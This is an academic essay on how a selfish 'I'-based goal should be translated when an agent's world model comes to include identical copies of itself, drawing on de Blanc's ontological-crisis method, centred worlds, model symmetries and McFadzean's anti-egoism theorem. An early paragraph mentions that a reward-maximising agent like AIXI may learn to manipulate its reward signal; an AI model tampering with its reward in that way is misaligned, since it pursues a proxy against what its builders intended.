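# Averaging a selfish goal over identical copies: how symmetry constrains the translation of indexical utilities

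## How a selfish goal meets a world with twins

An indexical utility, or selfish goal, is a goal that an agent states with the word "I" or "my", such as "maximise my welfare". Such goals pose no special problem for decision theory as long as it is clear which thing in the world the agent is. They become a problem when the agent comes to believe that the world contains an exact duplicate of it, because any description that picks out the agent then picks out the duplicate too. One response is to change the goal from the welfare of one individual to an average or total over all the duplicates. Whether this is a good response depends partly on what should happen to any goal when the agent replaces the picture of the world in which it first framed that goal.

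### Goals and the models they depend on

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The agent estimates how likely each of its actions is to lead to each state, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. To do this, it needs a world model, which describes the possible states, how they change, and what the agent would observe in them. The utility function is defined on the model's states, so if a better model with different states replaces it, the function no longer applies.

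*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis", using "ontology" to mean a world model. Suppose an agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. A quantum model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and then it is unclear what the goal means. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a more everyday example, an agent that gets utility 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent learns its own model, it has to find John Smith and his health among the variables it has learned, and possibly none of them will match.

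An agent could avoid all this by caring only about its own sensory inputs, since those stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change, one the agent may learn to manipulate. So the goal needs a translation, a rule that turns a utility function on the old model into one on the new model.

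### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses finite state models. At each time step, a model takes the agent's action as input, moves to one of $n$ hidden states, and outputs an observation. Each action $x$ has an $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$, whose columns hold the transition probabilities from each state. Another matrix, $A$, holds the probability of each observation in each state.

The translation runs backwards. Instead of asking where each old state went, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model $O_1$ to the old model $O_0$, which answers, for each new state, which old state it corresponds to. The map is stochastic: its answer can be a probability distribution over several old states. The translated utility is then $U \circ \phi$, which means "map back to the old model, then evaluate there":

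$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{r \in O_0} \phi_{rs}\, U(r).$$

If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 1 with weight 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with weight 0.3, its utility is 0.7.

Plenty of maps would fit that description, so de Blanc sets out three desiderata for a good one:

1. The structure of the two models should determine $\phi$. How anyone has labelled the states is irrelevant.
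2. If the two models are isomorphic (the same model under different names), $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, matching each state to its counterpart.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism.

The third matters in practice, because the point of changing models is to get a different one. De Blanc expects it to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. The seemingly minor requirement about labels causes all the difficulty once a model contains duplicates.

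To turn the desiderata into a procedure, de Blanc adds a second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, from old states to new ones. The two maps together should let either model simulate the other: translate a state across, apply an action there, translate back, and the result should be close to what the home model predicts. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best pair of maps minimises

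$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in both $A$ terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. The surrounding text in the paper supports the form above.)

In De Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and kept the best map $\phi$ from the new corridor to the old one. It sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and each cell next to an end to the old cell next to that end. The middle cell,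 which has no counterpart, splits about evenly between the two old interior cells, with weight 0.503 on the left one and 0.496 on the right. The old utility was 1 for the last cell and 0 elsewhere. Composing it with $\phi$ gives 1 for the right end of the longer corridor and 0 for the other four cells, which is what most people would have said the agent should want.

This example suits the method because the corridor's two ends differ in the model. They look different to the agent, and if someone flipped the corridor end for end, the action "left" would carry the agent right. The search can use these differences to tell the ends apart. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a starting point for work on the problem.

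*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist. Two agents make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables, and each agent's hidden variables must account for all the dependence between the observables. Under those assumptions, one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's if and only if its value can be worked out from any one of the observables. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and the chunks' microscopic details are independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore have less trouble translating its goal than it first appears. The result helps a selfish agent little, since separate chunks of the world do not each contain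 a record of which inhabitant is "me".

### Where "I" goes in a description of the world

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to appear in its own model, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. But a model can include the agent, down to the last detail, without indicating that this item is the one doing the modelling. Philosophers mark the difference with two terms. An uncentred world is a complete description of a world that leaves out which inhabitant is "me". A centred world is an uncentred world together with a marked individual who is "me". Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, explains this with an image taken from the philosopher David Lewis: an uncentred world is like a map, and a centred world is like the same map with a "you are here" arrow. (Saying exactly what the arrow points at can be delicate. A person and a time will not do if a time traveller is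 standing next to an earlier self. Two people in separate rooms raise no such difficulty.)

To describe a selfish want, we have to specify which person in the world is the one who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives a case in which one person wants to lead and another wants to follow. They want different things and will behave differently, yet they favour exactly the same uncentred worlds, those in which the first leads and the second follows.

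Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, makes the point with Lingens, an amnesiac borrowed from John Perry, who is lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford who must go downstairs to get out and one at Harvard's Widener library who must go up. Each amnesiac can go up or down, which makes four kinds of uncentred world. Lingens may be either man in each kind, so he has eight possibilities to consider. If both men go down, the Stanford man gets out and the Widener man stays lost, so whether Lingens likes that world depends on which man he is.

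Lewis thinks decision theory needs very little change. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of uncentred ones, and the rest stays the same. A selfish goal then becomes a function $u(w, i)$ of a world $w$ and a marked inhabitant $i$. If an agent believes it is alone, $i$ makes no difference, because each world it considers has only one inhabitant to mark. Such an agent can write its selfish goal as a plain function of states, as de Blanc's method requires, without noticing that it has left out $i$.

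### Two rooms and a prize

Suppose an agent believes it is alone in a room. Its model has two states, "prize" and "no prize". Its goal is "I get the prize", so $U$ is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

It now adopts a better model, in which two identical rooms have identical occupants, A and B, with the same memories, goal and view. A prize worth 1 may go to A, B, both or neither, so there are four states. The modeller uses the letters to tell the occupants apart, but nothing in either room corresponds to them.

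Exchanging A and B throughout this model leaves its structure and predictions unchanged. A relabelling that does this is called a symmetry, or automorphism, of the model. The model has two symmetries: $e$, which changes nothing, and $s$, which swaps A and B. Together they form a group, a collection of operations that includes doing nothing, a way to undo each operation, and the result of performing any two in succession. Swapping twice restores the original arrangement, so $s$ undoes itself.

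The orbit of a thing is everything the group can turn it into, and its stabiliser is the set of operations that leave it unchanged. The orbit of A is $\{A, B\}$, and its stabiliser contains only $e$. B counts as A's twin because a symmetry exchanges them. Among the four states, "only A gets the prize" and "only B gets the prize" form one orbit, since the swap turns each into the other. "Both get it" and "neither gets it" are each alone in their orbits, because the swap leaves them unchanged, and the stabiliser of each is the whole group. For any finite group, the size of a thing's orbit times the size of its stabiliser equals the size of the group, which here is 2.

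To translate the goal, the agent has to match the new states to the old ones. It can take its old self to be A, so that a new state matches the old "prize" state whenever A gets a prize. Or it can take its old self to be B.

| New state | Utility if "I" is A | Utility if "I" is B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets a prize | 0 | 0 |
| Only A gets a prize | 1 | 0 |
| Only B gets a prize | 0 | 1 |
| Both get a prize | 1 | 1 |

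The translations agree when the occupants fare equally well and conflict when they don't. The matrices for the two maps differ only by a swap of two columns. If that swap leaves the new model's own matrices unchanged, de Blanc's score gives both maps exactly the same total, provided the companion map $\phi^{-1}$ is relabelled to match. The method doesn't fit this case neatly, because de Blanc's models have a single stream of observations and a single stream of actions. Connecting those streams to A alone would break the tie, but only by assuming in advance that A is "me".

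The tie also exposes a tension between the first two desiderata that de Blanc does not discuss. Suppose the agent already had the two-room model and received a copy with only the names changed. The second desideratum requires an isomorphism, but there are two, one matching A to the copy's first occupant and the other to its second. The first desideratum requires choosing between them by structure alone, and the structure is the same either way.

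McFadzean (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, which credits ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, finds the same ambiguity with survival in place of a prize. If exactly one of two copies survives, "I survive" is worth 1 when "I" refers to the survivor and 0 when it refers to the other copy, although the physical facts are the same in both readings.

A fuller account of who "I" am does not obviously help. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to build a selfish agent, and each has a problem when the agent has an identical twin. One is to put a detailed description of the agent in its goal, but any description that fits A also fits B. Another is to have the agent start by caring about everyone, then stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observations as it has. B has seen everything A has seen, so A never stops caring about B. The third is to base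 utility on the agent's own perceptions. That goal needs no translating, but the agent still has to predict what it will perceive, and an uncentred model predicts what A and B will each see without specifying which prediction is the agent's own.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests that a self-interested goal doesn't need a description, because it can work like a file offset in a computer's memory, which refers to whatever data is at that position on the machine that holds the offset. On that reading, "I" means A in A's head and B in B's head. This is Lewis's $u(w, i)$ again, and it is well defined once $i$ is specified. But it gives two utility functions, one for each occupant, and the agent was looking for a single function on the four states of its new model.

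The proposed remedy requires the translated goal to give every state the same value before and after A and B trade places. This turns "I get the prize" into an average, or a total, of what the two occupants get.

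## Finding the symmetries that exchange the agent with its twins

Two people can be unable to tell which of them they are and still not be interchangeable. So before the agent constrains its translated goal, it has to check that trading places with the other occupant is a symmetry of its new model. If the model is finite, the agent can check this by comparing tables of probabilities.

### What a relabelling has to preserve

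In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study agents that train separately and then have to cooperate without shared names for their actions and observations. They therefore had to define when two descriptions are the same problem under different labels. If we compare a model with itself, their definition becomes a test for symmetries.

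A relabelling $g$ permutes the agents and permutes the states. If it sends agent $i$ to agent $j$, it also has to match $i$'s actions one to one with $j$'s actions, and $i$'s observations with $j$'s. Write $gs$ for the state that $g$ turns $s$ into. A joint action $a$ lists what every agent does, and in $ga$ agent $j$ does the counterpart of what $i$ does in $a$. Joint observations $o$ work the same way. Then $g$ is a symmetry if, for all states, actions and observations,

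$$\begin{aligned} P(gs' \mid gs, ga) &= P(s' \mid s, a),\\ O(go \mid gs', ga) &= O(o \mid s', a),\\ b_0(gs) &= b_0(s). \end{aligned}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, $O$ is the probability that the agents observe $o$ when they get there, and $b_0$ is the prior probability that the world starts in a given state. Treutlein and colleagues have a fourth equation, for rewards. Whether a selfish agent should include it is a separate question, and the most important one in the test.

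To try the three equations on the two rooms, give each occupant a button. Both rooms start empty. An occupant who presses gets a prize with probability 0.9, and one who waits gets a prize with probability 0.1, independently of what happens next door. If exactly one of them presses, the chances are:

| New state | A presses, B waits | A waits, B presses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets a prize | 0.09 | 0.09 |
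| Only A gets a prize | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Only B gets a prize | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Both get a prize | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Swapping A and B exchanges the two middle rows and the columns, which gives back the same table. Exchanging only the rows would not preserve the table, since 0.81 would have to equal 0.01. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more familiar example from tic-tac-toe, where a cross in one corner is as good as a cross in any other, provided that the available moves rotate with the board.

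The swap also passes the rest of the check. If both occupants press or both wait, each has the same chance of being the only winner. Each sees whether there is a prize in their own room, so A sees the same thing when only A gets a prize as B sees when only B gets one. The prior puts all its weight on the state with two empty rooms, which the swap leaves unchanged.

Small changes to the set-up would stop the swap from being a symmetry. If B had no button, A's two actions could not be matched with B's one. If A's room already held a prize with probability 0.3 and B's with probability 0.2, the swap would change the prior. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use symmetries to sort agents into types. They leave the prior out of their basic test because they want types that do not depend on where the world starts, but they include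 it when they compare the agents' expected returns. For a selfish agent, the basic test must include the prior, because an occupant with a better chance of a prize is not in the same position as one with a worse chance.

The definition allows some swaps that it should exclude. If A's walls are green and B's are red, a relabelling can match "green" with "red", so the swap passes even though each occupant can tell from the walls which one they are. Wang and Lawry address this by having the modeller declare in advance which relabellings are candidates. For translating a selfish goal, it is sensible to require that actions and observations keep their names, as De Blanc's method already does by relabelling only the hidden states. The different wall colours then rule out the swap, and a twin has to see what the agent sees.

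With more than two occupants, two of them can be twins even if no symmetry swaps them and leaves the others in place. Suppose three rooms form a ring, and each occupant can pass notes only to the room on the right. Swapping two occupants and leaving the third in place would reverse the direction of the notes, so it is not a symmetry. Moving everyone one room to the right is a symmetry, and repeating it takes any occupant to any room. All three therefore belong to one orbit and are twins, even though only three of the six possible rearrangements are symmetries. Wang and Lawry make the same point about three agents in a cycle.

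### Feeling the same is not enough

The Sleeping Beauty problem, described in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), is the best-known case of someone who cannot tell where they are in the world. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once, on Monday, if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking, so if the coin lands tails, her Monday and Tuesday wakings feel exactly the same.

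Yet no symmetry exchanges the two days. The heads world, which has probability 1/2, contains a waking on Monday and none on Tuesday. Exchanging the days turns it into a world with a waking on Tuesday and none on Monday, which has probability 0. Elga points out that the researchers could wait to toss the coin until after the Monday waking, because that waking happens however the coin lands. Even if the coin always landed tails, no symmetry would exchange the days. Both wakings would be certain, but a Monday waking leads to another waking and a Tuesday waking does not, so the transition probabilities would differ.

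Elga nonetheless argues that if Beauty learns the coin landed tails, she should give equal credence to the Monday and Tuesday wakings. His argument depends on the two wakings feeling alike and belonging to the same uncentred world, but neither fact makes them interchangeable. Invariance under model symmetries therefore does not constrain how Beauty weighs the two days, and the case for averaging over them needs another argument. For example, a goal that counted only Monday's welfare would satisfy the invariance, even though Beauty could not tell on waking whether that day counted.

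The same gap appears between different people. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain in a moon base who is about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a message saying that a duplicate, Dup, is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and that Dup's captors will torture him unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil and Dup are in the same subjective state. Elga calls two centred worlds "similar" if they share an uncentred world and feel the same from the inside, and argues that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. But swapping Dr. Evil and Dup does not preserve the transitions, because refusing to surrender leads to torture for Dup and leaves Dr. Evil free to launch the bomb.

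Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects Elga's principle, partly because he thinks it confuses uncertainty with risk by treating someone who doesn't know the odds as if they knew the odds were even. The test for a symmetry does not depend on who is right, because it compares the probabilities of states and does not use how confident an occupant should be of being A or B.

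Even a perfect duplicate in a perfect replica can fail the test if the model goes back far enough. In another of Elga's cases, researchers duplicate a man called Al and his surroundings while he sleeps. If the model starts when the two wake up, it may well have a symmetry that exchanges them. But if it starts the evening before, it contains only Al at first, and exchanging him with the duplicate produces an evening that never took place. So if the agent's world model includes the past, copying someone does not give the original a twin in the strict sense, though two copies made from the same original in the same way could still be twins of each other.

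An incubator that makes people from scratch avoids the trouble with originals. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses a version in which a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, in separate, identical rooms. If the machine always fills Room 1 first, swapping the rooms fails for the same reason as swapping the days in Sleeping Beauty, because a world with someone in Room 2 and nobody in Room 1 has probability 0.

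Swapping the people can still work. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and gives probability 1/4 to heads with only Beauty, 1/4 to heads with only Snow White, and 1/2 to tails with both. Swapping them exchanges the two heads worlds, which are equally likely, and leaves the tails world unchanged. If the model records who is in which room after tails, the two arrangements must also be equally likely. If the machine always made Beauty first, the heads worlds would have probabilities 1/2 and 0, and this swap would fail too.

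The symmetry depends to an uncomfortable degree on how the worlds are described. The swap of persons exists only in a model that has separate worlds for "only Beauty exists" and "only Snow White exists", even though the two people differ only in their names. A model that identifies people by their rooms has a single heads world and no symmetry. Two modellers could agree on every observation anyone will ever make and still disagree about whether the occupants are twins. Armstrong finds a related split between two definitions of selfishness. They differ on whether Beauty cares about a heads world that contains only Snow White, and they lead her to pay different prices for a bet on the coin.

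### Does the utility function count as structure?

Treutlein and colleagues' fourth equation requires the reward to be the same before and after the relabelling, as is usual for decision problems. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) and *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) both include this requirement in their definitions. People usually look for these symmetries so that an algorithm can treat equivalent states as one and solve a smaller problem. The rewards have to match because merging a state worth 1 with a state worth 0 would make the solution wrong.

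Under this rule, the swap is not a symmetry of the agent's decision problem when the goal is "A gets the prize", because the state in which only A gets a prize is worth 1 and its image under the swap is worth 0. The only symmetry left is the one that changes nothing, so A's orbit contains only A and there is nothing to average.

Game theorists also count payoffs as structure that a symmetry must preserve, but they relabel the payoffs along with the players. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that goes back to John Nash. If a symmetry sends player $i$ to player $j$, then $j$ must get after the relabelling what $i$ got before it. The definition needs payoffs because a game written as a table of choices and payoffs has no transitions or observations, so only the payoffs can distinguish one choice from another.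 In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players want opposite things, but a symmetry can still exchange them, though only if it also flips one player's choices.

The selfish occupants of the two rooms pass this version of the test. If $U_A$ is 1 when A gets a prize and $U_B$ is 1 when B does, then $U_B(gs) = U_A(s)$ for every state $s$. The pair of utility functions is equivariant, meaning that swapping the occupants swaps the functions. Neither function is invariant on its own, and neither occupant has to care about the other.

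So counting utility as part of the structure never leads to an average. If the agent holds one selfish function fixed, the swap is no longer a symmetry. Letting each function move with its owner preserves the symmetry but leaves both occupants as selfish as before. The agent has a reason to average only when it leaves utility out, finds that the swap is a symmetry of what remains, and then looks for a single utility function on the states that is invariant under the swap.

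Utility is left out because the agent does not yet have a utility function on the new model. Using either candidate, "A gets the prize" or "B gets the prize", to decide which symmetries count would assume the answer. De Blanc's first desideratum also supports leaving utility out, since the structure that is supposed to determine the map consists of transitions and observations. Armstrong's example of two nationalists shows how the circularity arises. Both believe in "my country right or wrong", and they can be identical people as long as the sentence keeps its pronoun. Once each replaces "my country" with the name of a country, they no longer agree. Writing A's name into the goal has the same effect on the occupants.

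Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide a precedent for describing an environment before giving anyone a goal in it. They define a "rewardless" decision process, which has states, actions and transitions but no goal, and study optimal behaviour under many different reward functions. Rearranging the states turns one reward function into others, and these form an orbit. If one part of the environment contains a copy of another part plus some further options, at least as many functions in each orbit favour the part with more options as favour the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with permutations of an observer's beliefs about the reward. However, Turner and colleagues permute states in ways that need not preserve the transitions, and they count reward functions instead of averaging them. Their work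 gives no reason to think that a goal added to such an environment must be symmetric.

For the translation problem as de Blanc posed it, utility should stay out of the structure that symmetries must preserve. The argument for including it is that a particular occupant is doing the reasoning, so a symmetry must keep that occupant fixed, and only the identity does. But this is an argument for keeping the centred function $u(w, i)$, which still leaves the agent with one utility function per occupant. Once an agent has its goal and only wants to solve its decision problem efficiently, the structure should include the reward.

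Under Wang and Lawry's preferred test, an exchange passes if, for every policy the agents could follow, relabelling the policy and then evaluating it gives the relabelled values. This is more permissive than comparing transitions, observations and rewards one by one. They construct a game in which exchanging two agents changes some transition probabilities without changing anyone's expected reward, so the exchange passes their test and fails the stricter one. But evaluating a policy requires rewards, so an agent that has yet to choose its utility function cannot use their test.

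They also show that a shared goal does not make agents interchangeable. If two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the number the first agent chose, they have identical interests but different roles. When a weighted total of all the agents' rewards replaces their individual rewards, Wang and Lawry can guarantee that an exchange remains a symmetry if the agents it exchanges have equal weights. The goal "A gets the prize" gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, and in the two rooms this difference is enough to stop the swap from being a symmetry.

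### How hard symmetries are to find

Checking a proposed relabelling takes one pass through the model's tables, but finding one that works can take much longer because there are so many to try. Two players with ten actions each allow about 26 trillion relabellings.

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that finding the symmetries of a decision process is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. A fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. Leaving out the rewards does not remove the difficulty, because a network's links can be encoded as possible transitions. When Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2025, there was no known algorithm for graph isomorphism whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, though the best one, by László Babai, comes fairly close.

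Tewolde and colleagues study whether any symmetry sends one player to another, which is what a selfish agent would want to know. They prove that deciding this is also as hard as graph isomorphism, even for two players with exactly opposed interests. But if the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can find all the symmetries in polynomial time. Polynomial time is also enough to find all the symmetries that keep every action's name and permute only the players, which is the restriction that suits twins.

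These fast algorithms take the full table of payoffs as input, and that table grows exponentially with the number of players. For games written more compactly, where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, the general problem is hard again, even when each player has only two actions. A world model would almost certainly be written compactly, and it also has hidden states to match up.

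In practice the search is often faster than the theory suggests. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran recommend using existing graph isomorphism software, which performs well on average. *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms* reports quick results for models in which the agent only partly observes the state, because the networks that represent these models have few links. Wang and Lawry offer no general search method. They warn that the modeller must justify the list of candidate relabellings independently of the desired result, because agents can become twins when relabellings are added to the list and stop being twins when relabellings are removed.

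An agent that has just learned it has a duplicate may not need to search for a symmetry. It already has a candidate, which pairs each part of its own room with the matching part of the duplicate's room, and it only has to compare the tables to check it.

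## The argument that the translated goal must be invariant

The case for averaging rests on the claim that if exchanging the twins leaves the new model unchanged, it must also leave the translated goal unchanged. The argument for this claim has four premises.

1. The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of their parts make no difference.
2. The new model has a symmetry that exchanges the agent with a twin.
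3. Nothing in the link between the old model and the new one favours one twin over the other.
4. The translated goal is a single function of uncentred worlds.

It follows that the translated goal gives every world the same value before and after the twins trade places.

Premise 1 is de Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant. The agent can confirm premise 2 by comparing tables, as with the two rooms. Premise 3 concerns any information outside the two models that could identify which occupant continues the agent's old self, such as a note reading "you are in A's room". Premise 4, which looks like a formality, is that the goal assigns one number to each state, with no further input for which occupant is "me".

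### Deriving the invariance

Let $M$ be the new model and $L$ the link between the models, and keep the old model and the old goal fixed. A translation $\tau$ takes $M$ and $L$ and returns a utility function $U' = \tau(M, L)$ on the states of $M$. By premise 1, if we rename everything in $M$ and $L$ using some renaming $r$, the translation returns the same function under the new names:

$$\tau(rM, rL)(rw) = \tau(M, L)(w).$$

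This holds for every renaming, whether or not it is a symmetry. Now let $r$ be the swap $s$. By premise 2, $sM = M$. By premise 3, $sL = L$. Therefore

$$U'(sw) = \tau(M, L)(sw) = \tau(sM, sL)(sw) = \tau(M, L)(w) = U'(w).$$

Premise 4 comes in through the notation, because $U'(w)$ depends on a world and nothing else.

In the two-room example, swapping A and B turns "only A gets a prize" into "only B gets a prize", so $U'$ must give those two states the same value. This rules out "A's welfare", which gives them 1 and 0, and "B's welfare", which gives them 0 and 1.

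The symmetry argument doesn't by itself produce an average, because many other goals are also invariant. An invariant function can assign any three numbers to no prizes, one prize and two prizes. For example, "at least one occupant gets a prize" is invariant, and so is "nobody gets a prize". If the translation also has to agree with the old goal wherever the two selfish readings agree, then the outcome with no prizes has value 0 and the outcome with two has value 1, but the value of a single prize is still open.

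The derivation also assumes that the translation always returns the same function from the same input. A rule that picked "A's welfare" or "B's welfare" by tossing a coin would treat the names evenly and still return a selfish goal every time. De Blanc's search could behave like this, because it starts from random values and would probably settle on one of two equally good maps by chance. But tossing a coin would be a strange way to preserve selfishness, because if each occupant tossed a separate one, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that A ended up working for B and B for A.

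### McFadzean's theorem

The most direct published version of the argument is McFadzean's *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, dated 15 December 2025. It belongs to a long series on "Axionic Agency", McFadzean's name for a set of conditions that an agent must meet to remain coherent when it reflects on itself. *Axionic Papers*, a collection of study notes on the series, gives the theorem and proof in a short form. (The writer of the notes describes them as interpretations and summaries, so the original may take more care over some steps.)

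McFadzean assigns values to histories, which are complete courses of events, instead of to states. A relabelling $\pi$ of the entities in a model is "model-preserving" if the relabelled model has the same structure and makes the same predictions about everything except who is "me". This is close to a model symmetry. A valuation $V$ is "representation-invariant" if

$$V(h) = V(\pi \cdot h)$$

for every history $h$ and every model-preserving relabelling $\pi$. If the equation fails for some history and relabelling, McFadzean calls the valuation "essentially indexical".

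The theorem applies when no non-indexical predicate in the model distinguishes two entities, $a$ and $b$, and swapping them preserves the model. It states that if "I" refers to $a$, a valuation that privileges whatever "I" refers to is essentially indexical. The proof takes a history $h$ in which $a$ satisfies the privileged condition, such as surviving, and $b$ does not. The egoist values $h$ highly. In $\pi \cdot h$, $b$ satisfies the condition and $a$ does not, but the valuation still privileges $a$, so the egoist values $\pi \cdot h$ less. McFadzean concludes that the egoist assigns different values to two descriptions of the same physical world.

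The opening of the proof needs repair. If no predicate distinguishes $a$ from $b$, it is hard to see how only one of them could survive in $h$, since "survives" is a non-indexical predicate. The condition has to apply to the model as a whole, so that whatever can happen to $a$ can happen to $b$ with the same probability, even if their fates differ within a single history. The model must also contain a history in which their fates do differ. If a machine always gave both occupants a prize or neither, "A gets the prize" would already be invariant, and the theorem would not rule it out.

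The next step is that the valuation "still privileges $a$" after the swap. This is true if "I" still refers to $a$ while everything else changes places. But if the reference of "I" moves with the entities, then after the swap the egoist is $b$, $b$ survives, and the value is as high as before. The difference appears in the proof because the valuation $V(h)$ has no input for who is doing the valuing, which is premise 4 again.

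McFadzean's survival example, in which "I survive" is worth 1 or 0 depending on which copy "I" refers to, illustrates the same point by applying two valuations to one history, whereas the theorem applies one valuation to two histories. If $V_a$ is the valuation with "I" referring to $a$, and $V_b$ the one with "I" referring to $b$, then $V_b(h) = V_a(\pi \cdot h)$. The numbers match, but they mean different things. A single agent would be inconsistent if it gave one history two values, whereas two agents may value it differently simply because they want different things.

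The claim that $h$ and $\pi \cdot h$ describe the same physical world also has a problem. If A and B are two physical people in two physical rooms, a prize in one room is a different event from a prize in the other, however alike the rooms are. Philosophers who reject haecceitism would reply that worlds differing only in which individual plays which role are the same world. The two rooms would then have three states, with zero, one or two prizes, and no function of the state could be selfish. The egoist can accept this and still point out that, in the world with one prize, someone has it and someone doesn't.

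The theorem is correct once repaired, but it shows little more than that a valuation favouring $a$ over $b$ changes when $a$ and $b$ change places. To conclude from this that egoism is faulty, McFadzean needs a separate postulate, that a coherent agent must not value two descriptions differently "solely due to that relabeling". An egoist can accept the postulate and deny that it applies, because the valuations differ according to who gets the prize. McFadzean gives an agent that notices the problem three options: fix the reference of "I" arbitrarily, randomise it, or eliminate it. The list omits the option of keeping "I" and letting its reference depend on who is thinking.

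Osherson and Weinstein (2012) had already stated a similar condition in *Quantified preference logic*, which studies a formal language for sentences about preferences. They count two worlds as isomorphic if some permutation of the individuals turns one into the other, and they call a model "utility-invariant" if isomorphic worlds always have the same utility. They prove that some formula holds in every utility-invariant model but not in every model of their logic, so someone can violate the condition without violating the logic of preference itself.

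One of their own examples is a selfish preference, in which the speaker would rather be the only one to find a ton of gold than have everyone find one. They add that the speaker may feel differently if the finder is likely to be someone else. If the people are otherwise alike, a utility-invariant model can't represent that difference. Their condition is also stricter than the four premises require, because it compares worlds one pair at a time. It would equate "only A gets a prize" with "only B gets a prize" even if A had a much better chance of winning and swapping A and B was not a symmetry of the model.

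### The selfish family that respects the symmetry

The main objection to the argument is that a selfish goal can respect the symmetry without being invariant. Suppose the translation returns a function $u'(w, i)$ of a world and a marked occupant, in place of a single function of worlds. Premises 1 to 3 can stay as they are. A renaming now has to rename the marked occupant as well, and the derivation that gave $U'(sw) = U'(w)$ gives

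$$u'(sw, si) = u'(w, i).$$

This is equivariance, which in the two rooms means $u_B(sw) = u_A(w)$. The goal "I get the prize" satisfies it everywhere:

| Centred world | Value | After the swap | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets a prize, "I" am A | 0 | Neither gets a prize, "I" am B | 0 |
| Only A gets a prize, "I" am A | 1 | Only B gets a prize, "I" am B | 1 |
| Only B gets a prize, "I" am A | 0 | Only A gets a prize, "I" am B | 0 |
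| Both get a prize, "I" am A | 1 | Both get a prize, "I" am B | 1 |

The swap always moves the "me" marker, so the eight centred worlds form four pairs, each with one world centred on A and one centred on B. Equivariance therefore determines B's goal once A's is given, but doesn't limit what A can want.

With more occupants, equivariance does constrain each goal a little. Suppose there are three rooms and any two occupants can trade places. Exchanging B and C leaves A where it is, so A's goal must treat B and C alike. This rules out "I want the prize, but if I can't have it, I want B to get it" but allows "my welfare". *Modal Exchangeability* (2026) has a similar rule for probabilities. It places an agent at one point in a network of possible worlds and requires the agent's prior to stay the same under those symmetries of the network that leave the agent's standpoint fixed, so the agent doesn't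 have to assign probabilities as if it might be standing somewhere else. The rule shows that a serious use of symmetry can keep the standpoint in place, though it can't settle what anyone should want because it is about beliefs.

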